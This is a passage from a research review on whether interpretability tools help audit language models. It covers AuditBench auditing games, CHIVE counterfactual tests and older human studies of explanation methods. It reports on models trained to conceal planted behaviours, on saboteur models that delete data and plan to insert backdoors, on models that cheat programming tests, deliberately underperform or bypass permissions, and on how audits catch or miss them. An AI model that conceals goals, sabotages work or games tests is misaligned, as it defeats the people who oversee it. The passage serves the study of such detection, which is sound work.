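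The five internals-based tools were SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. *Honesty steering* adds a direction calculated from the difference between honest and deceptive answers. The other kind uses the difference between confession-inducing openings and ordinary ones.

The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model, or 896 times in all, though repeated runs on one model aren't independent evidence.

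| What the agent had besides chat | Success across all models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Activation oracles and confession-based steering were the best tools that use model internals, but they did worse than all three scaffolded tools. SAEs and the logit lens added little on any type of model.

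How much the internals-based tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Planted through | Concealment training | Average effect of the five internals-based tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Milder | Within 1 point of chat alone |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

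Over all 56 models these effects nearly cancel, so on average an agent with an internals-based tool did about as well as one with chat alone. Honesty steering lowers this average a lot. The other four tools average about three points above chat. On the easiest models, those in the first row, these four average about 51%, while scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%.

On the hardest models, shown in the last row, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. *AuditBench* advises researchers to test tools on many kinds of models, because nobody knows which kind best represents the difficulty of auditing future systems.

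None of the 13 configurations includes a search of the training data. For the half of the models trained on documents, a search would have made the baseline unrealistically strong, because thousands of those documents describe the behaviour outright, whereas a real assistant's slant might come from many ordinary articles that never mention the assistant. But leaving search out gives the agent less access than a company's own developer would have.

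### The model that opposed AI regulation

One document-trained model with the milder concealment training expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. An agent that doesn't bring up specific legislation will probably miss this behaviour.

| What the agent had | Successful runs (of 16) | Difference from chat alone | Difference from the best black-box tools |
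|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 | – | −88 points |
| Chat and SAE features | 8 | +44 points | −44 points |
| Chat and activation oracles | 14 | +81 points | −6 points |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 15 | +88 points | – |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 15 | +88 points | – |

The SAE would have looked successful if the paper had compared it only with chat. It found features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. But the agent succeeded in seven fewer of 16 runs with the SAE than with a scaffolded black-box tool. Both comparisons are correct, and the two gaps are the same size (p ≈ .015 for each by Fisher's exact test).

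This is also an example of the elicitation confounder, because the SAE's contribution was a topic to ask about. The scaffolded tools in effect supply such topics too by trying many different prompts.

The experiment also doesn't measure how much an internals-based tool adds to the best black-box tool, because the agents never had both. That gain matters most to a well-equipped auditor. With 15 successes out of 16, there is almost no room for improvement on this model anyway, but there is plenty on the hardest models.

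The researchers had also tuned their tools on the model in this example. It was one of 12 they used for development, all with the milder concealment training, and the published results include these 12. The tuning may partly explain why internals-based tools helped on some models with milder training but on none of the types with stronger training. It can't be the only reason, because half of the 12 had learned from conversations, and these tools made almost no difference on models of that type.

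In another case, the black-box tools had a clear advantage. Models with a behaviour called Contextual Optimism give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and none of the internals-based tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a conversation-trained one. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

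The set-up may explain why the internals-based tools failed here. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools always reported on activations from the same 50 generic prompts, which the agent couldn't change. If none of those prompts mentions Anthropic, the activations may contain little sign of how the model treats the company's staff. The scaffolded tools could generate 100 new prompts per call and follow the agent's hints. A more even comparison would also let the agent look at SAE features on the generated prompts. Until someone runs that comparison, *AuditBench* shows which of these tools worked best, but not whether outputs are better evidence than activations.

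### The tool-to-agent gap

Running an agent 16 times on every model takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used two checks that need less while developing the tools. The first puts all of a tool's outputs into a single prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 and asks for ten guesses. The second gives a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the true behaviour and one output at a time, and asks whether the output is strong evidence for that behaviour. The researchers then count the models for which at least 10% of a tool's outputs are judged to be strong evidence.

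Tools that did well on these checks often failed to improve the agent's success, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. For honesty steering, for example, they tried nine steering strengths and chose the one that best balanced evidence of the planted behaviour against coherent text, yet the agent did far worse with the tool than without it.

The second check could overrate such a tool for two reasons. The judge is given the answer, so it can recognise a clue that an agent would overlook. False clues also have little effect on the score. Models with honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have, and a tool could pass even if only one in ten of its outputs contained a true confession and the rest contained false ones.

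The checks also used different inputs from the agents. For example, the SAE check used one short prompt asking about the model's goal, while the agent received features from 50 prompts. This difference may explain some of the gap, rather than how agents use evidence.

*AuditBench* identifies three ways in which agents fail to benefit from a tool, one of which is using it too little. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with plain text completion succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Agents also used prefilling badly, often making the model begin its response with words it would probably have produced anyway.

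Tools can also distract agents from behaviours they would otherwise find. Agents with chat alone found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but agents with the Petri conversations found it in only 37. Agents who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Petri helped with another behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, where successes rose from 17 to 41 out of 64. An average over all behaviours would not show these differences.

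The last difficulty is inferring the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE had a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. The same thing happens with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery.

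A low success rate can therefore mean that a tool provides poor evidence or that the agent handles good evidence poorly. The scaffolded tools show how much the agent's handling matters. Text completion did no better than chat when the agent wrote the prompts, but its success rate rose to 58% when a helper model wrote them. The researchers gave the SAE and the activation oracles several rounds of filtering, but the agent still had to work out what to ask. Better support might make these tools more useful, and the researchers acknowledge that further work could improve the results.

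Developers can still discard a tool without running an agent if its output contains no trace of the planted behaviour, because such a tool is unlikely to help anyone find it. But they need to run audits before claiming that a tool improves them.

### How the planting affects the contest

Planting a behaviour can damage a model in other ways, which can change which tools look useful. *How to train your model organism* gives an example from the *Pando* collection, where models follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. One of these models had learned to answer only yes or no, and gave no reasons when asked to explain itself. Questioning such a model reveals little, so the black-box baseline is weaker than it would be with a working assistant.

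The paper examined 80 of these models, then trained new versions with the same rules by a different method. The original models scored 86% as high as the undamaged base model on a test of chat quality, and the new versions made up much of that loss. The logit lens also tended to recover the rule better where retraining had restored more of the model's abilities. Damage can therefore weaken an internals-based tool as well as the baseline, and it isn't obvious which it weakens more.

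In the paper's own collection of 163 medical models with planted biases, black-box audits succeeded more often when the models' written reasoning mentioned the bias (rank correlation 0.79). Model quality also correlated with the results, but not in a consistent direction. An internals-based tool recovered more about racial bias from models with better medical knowledge, but less about gender bias from models with better chat quality. These are only correlations, so they don't show that damage to model quality changed the results.

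One remedy is to mix the altered model with the original. If W₀ stands for the original model's weights and W₁ for those after planting, the mixed model has weights

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

where q is between 0 and 1. On one model with an age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before. Smaller values brought the model's medical accuracy and its style of reasoning closer to the original's, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak for a useful test.

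A scan of 11,060 transcripts from *AuditBench* found that in about 20% of them the model continued past its answer and wrote the user's reply as well. Almost all of these came from models with the stronger concealment training. The researchers traced the problem to training examples that had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. The older figures in the March blog post are similar, at about 37% for chat alone and over 50% for the best tools.

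Even without such faults, planted behaviours may favour tools that use a model's internals. *AuditBench* cites evidence that narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations, whereas a problem that develops gradually over long training may leave more diffuse traces.

### Can agents stand in for people?

Agents make auditing games repeatable, but Anthropic says its agents sometimes struggle in ways people wouldn't, such as losing track of their findings in a long investigation. It says this limits what the results show about which tools would help human auditors.

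Tests with agents could understate or overstate the SAE's value to a human auditor. A programmer who saw the SAE feature about competitive programming might immediately think of faked test results, in which case the agents understate its value. But if she would have thought to ask about AI regulation without any help, they overstate it. Similarly, *AuditBench* predicts that more capable agents will use raw tools better, but they may also need the tools less. The study has no human comparison group to show which effect is larger.

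Some of the disagreement is about whether scores are the right goal. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) presents auditing as a field that could make measurable progress. In a reply, the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls the phrase "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He thinks great science comes from new models and concepts that nobody can compare quantitatively with the old ones.

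Ngo has a point about basic research, because a count of planted behaviours found might not reflect a better understanding of a model's goals. But his objection has less force against using scores to choose tools for an audit. The claim that a tool helps auditors find problems is a claim about success rates, and it still needs testing even if it relies on new concepts.

A blind audit in January 2026 allows a small comparison between an agent alone and a person working with its results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless models. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits,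 had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

He classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time, or 10% if he knew there were three saboteurs.

The automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. The agent's results also contained evidence against the other two, and its summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage. But the agent left this out of its overall report, and the sabotage didn't stand out in the average scores because the harmless models also misbehaved in many small ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

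A study that used only the agent would have concluded that these conversations were enough to catch one saboteur in three, but a skilled reader could catch all of them. This is direct evidence that testing a tool with an agent can understate how much it helps people, though the evidence comes from one expert and five models. The harmless models were also unusually hard to tell from the saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded on its own if the saboteurs had been compared with the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less.

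The audit relied on conversations and their transcripts, so it shows how strong a black-box baseline can be when an expert runs it. The expert still missed some of the evidence. For example, when asked to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed," outside its role as an assistant, one saboteur wrote that it planned to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors".

These models were easy to audit because nobody had trained them to hide their behaviour, and one model's written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues want future games to include models that conceal their aims, sabotage more subtly or recognise when they are being tested. Black-box access may not be enough to audit such models. *AuditBench* cites another contest in which it wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

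## Tests on behaviours nobody planted

If planting a behaviour leaves marks in the activations that ordinary training doesn't, a tool that succeeds in auditing games by detecting those marks might be useless to a developer whose assistant became slanted during ordinary training.

### Traces of narrow training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such marks in 33 models with planted behaviours. Some models had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Others gave risky financial advice or played a game in which they hid a secret word.

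The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through each altered model and its original version, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

δ = h(after planting) − h(before planting)

The researchers then averaged δ over all the texts for each of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the planted subject, but when the researchers translated the average difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to that subject, depending on the model. When they added the difference to the cake model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote instructions for baking a cake.

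An investigator agent then tried to work out what each model had learned. It could question both versions of the model, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Models with a score of 2 or more | Models with a score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

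A score of 2 usually meant the agent had found the broad subject, and a score of 4 required details. The black-box agent had to think up its own questions. A helper model that wrote many varied prompts, as in *AuditBench*, might have narrowed the gap but probably wouldn't have closed it.

Minder and colleagues think the marks are a form of overfitting. Because every training text shares a subject, a model can reduce its training error by favouring that subject whatever the input. To test this, they reset the activations along δ to their original values. The models then predicted the planted documents less well, and two of the three models predicted ordinary web text better.

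Training for general conversation, which uses a broad mixture of data, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues suggest mixing unrelated text into the planted data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten planted ones weakened the trace considerably, and when the amounts were equal, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. But one of the models also learned the false facts less well.

### One behaviour, many training recipes

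In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether more realistic training makes planted behaviours harder to read. A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour. The researchers trained small models of about a billion parameters to state false facts about cakes, favour Italian food or bring up submarines in military conversations. They planted each behaviour in seven ways and adjusted the training until most versions showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one version simply because that version shows the behaviour more often.

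The most realistic recipe altered part of a model's original *preference data*, pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The slanted assistant could have acquired its slant this way. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 10.8% of attempts on models made with this recipe, compared with an average of 41.1% across all recipes. *Distillation*, in which an unaltered model learns from an altered model's answers, also made behaviours hard to identify. The average identification rate for distilled models was 16.3%, and it fell to 5.6% when the altered model had learned from preference data.

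In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in an equal share of unrelated text clearly lowered the score twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times, so it did not have the reliable effect that Minder and colleagues had found. The ranking of recipes also changed with the planted behaviour and the original model. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because reshuffling the training data for the cake models barely changed the scores.

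*How to train your model organism* gives a possible reason for some of these differences. In its medical models, training on preferences changed the original model less than training on demonstrations did, so tools may have had less to detect.

Szablewski and colleagues left models out of their main results if the behaviour was evident in ordinary answers to unrelated prompts, so their study doesn't show what the tools add to a good black-box method. They did find that two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in how readable they are. Nobody yet knows which recipe best resembles ordinary training, and a developer would need to know that before she could rely on a tool's score.

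### How CHIVE finds and explains odd behaviour

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing tools on behaviours that a model already has, but then they need another way to find out the right answers. *Would this change your answer?* obtains them by experiment. Its pipeline is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) and has four steps:

1. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
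2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question, which another model uses to count the behaviour from then on.
3. An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how much the rate of the behaviour has changed. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline drops cases with low scores.

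In one case, a user asked the open model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. A function in the script, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in one of 30 responses.

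Other edits tested rival explanations. Gemma made the error about 93% of the time when it was given the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code was not the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did only reduced the rate to 73%. Gemma apparently relied on names that suggest a range instead of following the arithmetic.

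Each investigation provides up to four claims for testing the tools. A claim states that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and the researchers discarded claims in between. With 30 answers on each side, chance alone can easily move a rate by 10 points, so the gap between the thresholds helps keep the labels reliable.

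The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from edits that the investigating agent chose to try. The researchers removed claims that described a vague mechanism, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or had results that did not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about the smaller Qwen3-8B.

### Adding tools to the transcript

A predictor agent read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had only this transcript, while in the other conditions it could also call one tool up to five times. With the activation oracle, it could ask a question about any passage. With the NLA or SAE tool, it could choose up to 32 tokens per call and receive either an NLA description or the 15 most active SAE features for each token.

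The table gives the AUROC for the claims about Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor's evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. No tool helped on Qwen3-8B either, where Opus was the only predictor.

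The NLA lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, because its descriptions made Opus more likely to answer that an edit wouldn't matter. Overall accuracy was therefore about 73% without the NLA and 72% with it. The rates at which the other two tools changed Opus's answers imply that its accuracy was 71% to 73% with each.

The researchers tried hard to get better results from the tools. They allowed two to ten calls per claim and 16 to 64 tokens per call. The largest gain in AUROC from any setting was 0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the instructions and settings for each tool overnight. For short transcripts, they also gave the predictor the NLA description of every token at once. None of these changes helped, even though the team included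 people who had helped to develop activation oracles and NLAs and presumably knew how to use them.

To see what was missing, they examined the NLA descriptions that Opus had requested for 479 true claims. Only three claims (0.6%) had a description explicitly stating that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Including the descriptions of every token in the transcripts raised this to 1.2%. These figures cover only the NLA, so the other tools might state causes more often.

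Weaker hints were more common. They appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to the transcript-based prediction improved the AUROC by only 0.001, because most of that information was already in the transcript.

An interpretability tool can help in some cases and mislead in others. In one case where it helped, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. A predictor judged the claim that Gemma would change its answer if the prompt said that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The claim was false, and the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25 because NLA descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't.

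In another case, Gemma called a tool for the streaming site Twitch and entered the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions were about famous streamers. Given these descriptions, the predictor lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, although the change did matter.

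### What the negative result covers

Predictors could read activations but not change them, so the test provides no evidence about steering or activation patching. The researchers excluded these methods because an agent that can intervene on the model comes close to running the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict.

For the same reason, the predictor couldn't query the target model. This made the baseline weaker than a developer's, because a developer could rename the parameters of randomNum and see what happens. The tools added nothing even to this restricted baseline, which makes the result more discouraging for behaviours of this kind.

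It also means that the task is a proxy, since nobody with access to the model needs to predict the effect of an edit. The researchers accept this, but argue that tools which read activations matter most for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. In their view, success on checkable questions of the same form would give people a reason to trust the tools on the uncheckable ones. The argument is sensible, but it holds only if both kinds of question need similar evidence, and the selection of cases gives some reason to doubt that they do.

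Every behaviour in the test occurs at least 30% of the time and has a cause that a prompt edit can expose. Most are fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. *Would this change your answer?* contrasts them with the cases in system cards (developers' reports on new models), such as a model writing code to fool a grader. The researchers think that more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer representations in the activations.

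System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed, such as that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The researchers point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it not believed this, which is a causal claim. They now think people should treat such claims as suggestive unless an experiment supports them. Most of these case studies also don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader would conclude from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed.

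In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement, co-author Sam Marks calls the test fair and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he had expected the tools to help more when studying inputs and outputs is very difficult. For example, to find out whether a model avoided harming someone because it recognised that it was being tested, researchers would have to vary how realistic the scenario is, and it's hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill a person.

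Marks is probably right that black-box methods are weakest there. However, the same difficulty prevents anyone from checking the tool's reports, so its errors would go unnoticed too. If a tool had failed on questions that can be checked, a developer would need other evidence for it before relying on it in such a case.

Another possibility is that the transcript already contains everything useful for predicting the outcome. Some edits may be unpredictable without running them, and nobody knows what the best possible score is. There was at least a little room for improvement, because after training on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B scored 0.015 higher than Opus on the full set of claims, before the quality filters (95% interval 0.002 to 0.027). On the filtered set it only matched Opus.

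### Finding a hypothesis

Supporters of these tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then test in other ways. CHIVE doesn't measure this, because its claims supply the hypothesis. The researchers therefore took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the English prompts that received Russian replies. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training data predate the NLA paper, and asked for five guesses at the cause.

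In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 listed it first in nine of ten attempts and Opus 4.5 in three. The original case left open whether the team would have thought of malformed training data without the NLA, and these results suggest that it might well have.

The test is small, and people who knew the answers wrote the descriptions. An NLA could still save time by indicating which guess to investigate first. But choosing between plausible hypotheses is much the same task as judging CHIVE's claims, where the NLA didn't help. It may be more useful for scanning thousands of conversations in which nobody has noticed anything odd yet. The researchers also mention this use but did not test it.

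CHIVE itself is a strong black-box method for this kind of problem. An investigation in the evaluation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees, not counting the cost of running the target model. The developer with the slanted assistant could use it to learn which words in a question trigger the slant, but she would still have to search for the part of the training data that was responsible.

### From planted to natural behaviour

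The researchers chose the three tools because all of them had helped in earlier auditing games, but the evidence for SAEs is mixed. *AuditBench*, one of the studies they cite, found that SAEs helped a lot with the model that opposed AI regulation but added little on average. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs and got so little valid signal that they left them out of their main results.

Results on planted behaviours may be so uneven because the models differ in how researchers trained them, how well they hide the behaviour and how good the available SAEs are. Another possible reason is that the four human teams in the first game could interpret features in ways that a small agent can't. In any case, results seem to change less between planted and natural behaviours for SAEs than for activation oracles, which were among the better internals-based tools in *AuditBench*.

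*Would this change your answer?* attributes the contrast to unusual content. A model that hides a secret word has that word in its activations although it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an agent can succeed by looking for content that doesn't fit the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. An NLA description of randomNum that mentions "min and max" can draw attention to those names, but they were already visible in the prompt.

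A forum reader suggested that many of the behaviours may be simple correlations from the training data, with little processing for a tool to detect. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show was listed first, and in four when it was listed last. In its written reasoning, the model attributed the choice to the show's fame. If lists in the training data tend to start with the best item, the model may simply have learned to favour the first item.

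The researchers offer three other explanations. Activations may not contain the link between cause and behaviour, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights. The link may be there, but current tools don't extract it. Or agents may need more help to use what the tools provide, as they did in *AuditBench*.

The task changed along with the origin of the behaviour, but these explanations all attribute the difference to the origin. The agent in an auditing game has to discover what is wrong, while the predictor in CHIVE's test already knows and has to judge whether one particular edit would change it. A tool could be good for the first task and poor for the second, whatever the origin of the behaviour.

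Two experiments could separate these factors. In the first, researchers would ask CHIVE's kind of question about planted behaviours. In the second, agents would look for natural oddities without a description of what to find. If the tools failed in the first but helped in the second, the type of question would be the main obstacle. The opposite result would mean that planted behaviours give a misleading picture of what the tools can do.

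## Evidence from practitioners and real debugging

CHIVE's predictors started with a described behaviour and a specific claim to judge. A developer often starts with less, perhaps one user's complaint that the assistant seems slanted, and nobody can tell her afterwards whether her diagnosis was right. The slant may also have more than one cause. If the training data favoured one side and the people who rated answers preferred that side's vocabulary, she may fix the data, see the slant shrink and stop too soon. Using a tool also takes time from her other work, and she eventually has to decide whether to release the model.

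Several experiments have kept some of these conditions. Most date from 2020 to 2022 and test older explanation methods on image classifiers or fraud models, so they are only indirect evidence about tools for language models. But participants had to make decisions with the tool's help, and in two of the experiments they were professionals doing their usual job.

### Faults that nobody mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an invented company that sells animal classifiers (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020). Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model predicted for each, and a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to the prediction. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, and gave a reason.

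One model was sound and four each had one fault. The faults were misleading backgrounds in the training photographs, wrong labels in the training data, weights reset by accident, and test photographs of breeds the model had never learned. Participants could catch the last three faults by reading the model's answers. They mostly rejected those models because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the heat maps.

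A model that relies on the background can still name the breed correctly, so heat maps should help most with this kind of fault. With two of the three kinds of heat map, the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the faulty one. With the third kind, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

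An automated test had given more encouraging results. The researchers trained another classifier on birds in front of a sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest, and compared its heat maps with maps for the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The maps contained the evidence, but people did not reliably act on it, much like the agents in *AuditBench*. The experiment with people can't show how much the maps helped, since every participant had them.

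A second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a group without explanations. The researchers also told only some participants about possible misleading signals. To create a fault, they added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To check that the model had learned to use this signal, they added it to pictures the model had placed in other classes and counted how often the model switched to the class associated with the signal. They counted a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

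Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. Besides heat maps, the study tested a concept method, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and a list of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
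|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who had not been warned, because none led them to reject the faulty model conclusively. Among people who had been warned, only the concept method led to conclusive rejection.

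The median ratings are slightly more favorable to the tools than this conclusion. People who had neither a warning nor an explanation gave both models a median rating of 4. Heat maps and the concept method lowered the faulty model's median to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so they made people more cautious about only the faulty model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company might well release a model with that rating. A lower rating also doesn't show that participants had identified the fault, since they might only have felt uneasy.

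Heat maps can also produce false alarms. The researchers scored how closely heat maps of pictures with a tag matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Across three tasks and four methods, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.41 to 0.81 for models that ignored it, so a tester who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude that the model relies on it. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blurred background.

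*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score different types of explanation on how well they help detect unknown spurious correlations, and its title claims that some may be effective. This is compatible with people missing faults, since an explanation can contain a detectable sign of a fault that they still overlook. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real-world scenarios and calls for a collection of carefully designed faulty models.

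Unlike the concept method, an SAE doesn't need someone to name the concept first. This removes one obstacle for the developer with the slanted assistant, but she still has to run the SAE on text that brings out the slant. If the assistant is slanted only when users ask about taxes, the features active on cooking questions may reveal nothing. The tester of an image classifier has the same problem if none of her pictures contains the tag. Each faulty model in the experiments also had only one fault, so they provide no evidence on whether people keep looking after finding the first.

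### Fraud analysts doing their usual job

Experiments with professionals can still lack the right comparison group. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier test in which five anaesthetists looked for patients at risk of low blood oxygen. The test compared the doctors' own judgement with their judgement when they also had a model's predictions and explanations. The predictions and explanations together helped, but the predictions alone might have helped as much.

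Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, avoided this problem in a study of three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real purchases from an online shop for which the shop's fraud model was uncertain. They first saw only the purchase details, then also the model's risk score, and finally also an explanation listing the six facts that most influenced the score. The explanations came from three methods. LIME needs only the model's outputs, while SHAP (in the version used here) and TreeInterpreter use the structure of the model's decision trees.

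| What the analysts saw | Purchases | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, although the difference from the score alone was not statistically significant. A study that left out the score-only condition would have found that a model with explanations saves time and lowers accuracy by a few points, but would not have shown that the score caused the loss.

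The researchers had made two simplifications. Half the purchases in their sample were fraudulent, far more than the analysts normally see, and their accuracy measure counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same three analysts at the same shop with a more realistic design. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, used 500 purchases per condition, and let analysts escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also added two placebo conditions. One explained the score with randomly chosen facts and the other with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

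Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that mistakes cost the shop. With the values they chose after talking to the analysts, this is

loss = (0.8 × B + 3 × F) / (4 × L)

where B is the value of the legitimate purchases that analysts blocked, F is the value of the frauds they approved, and L is the value of all legitimate purchases. The 4 reflects both the sale and the customer's expected future purchases. A missed fraud therefore costs almost four times as much as blocking a legitimate purchase of the same value.

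| What the analysts saw | Loss | Accuracy | Mean time | Decisions they felt sure of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 12% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 24% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 33% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 36% |
| With random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s | About as with the score |
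| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s | About as with the score |

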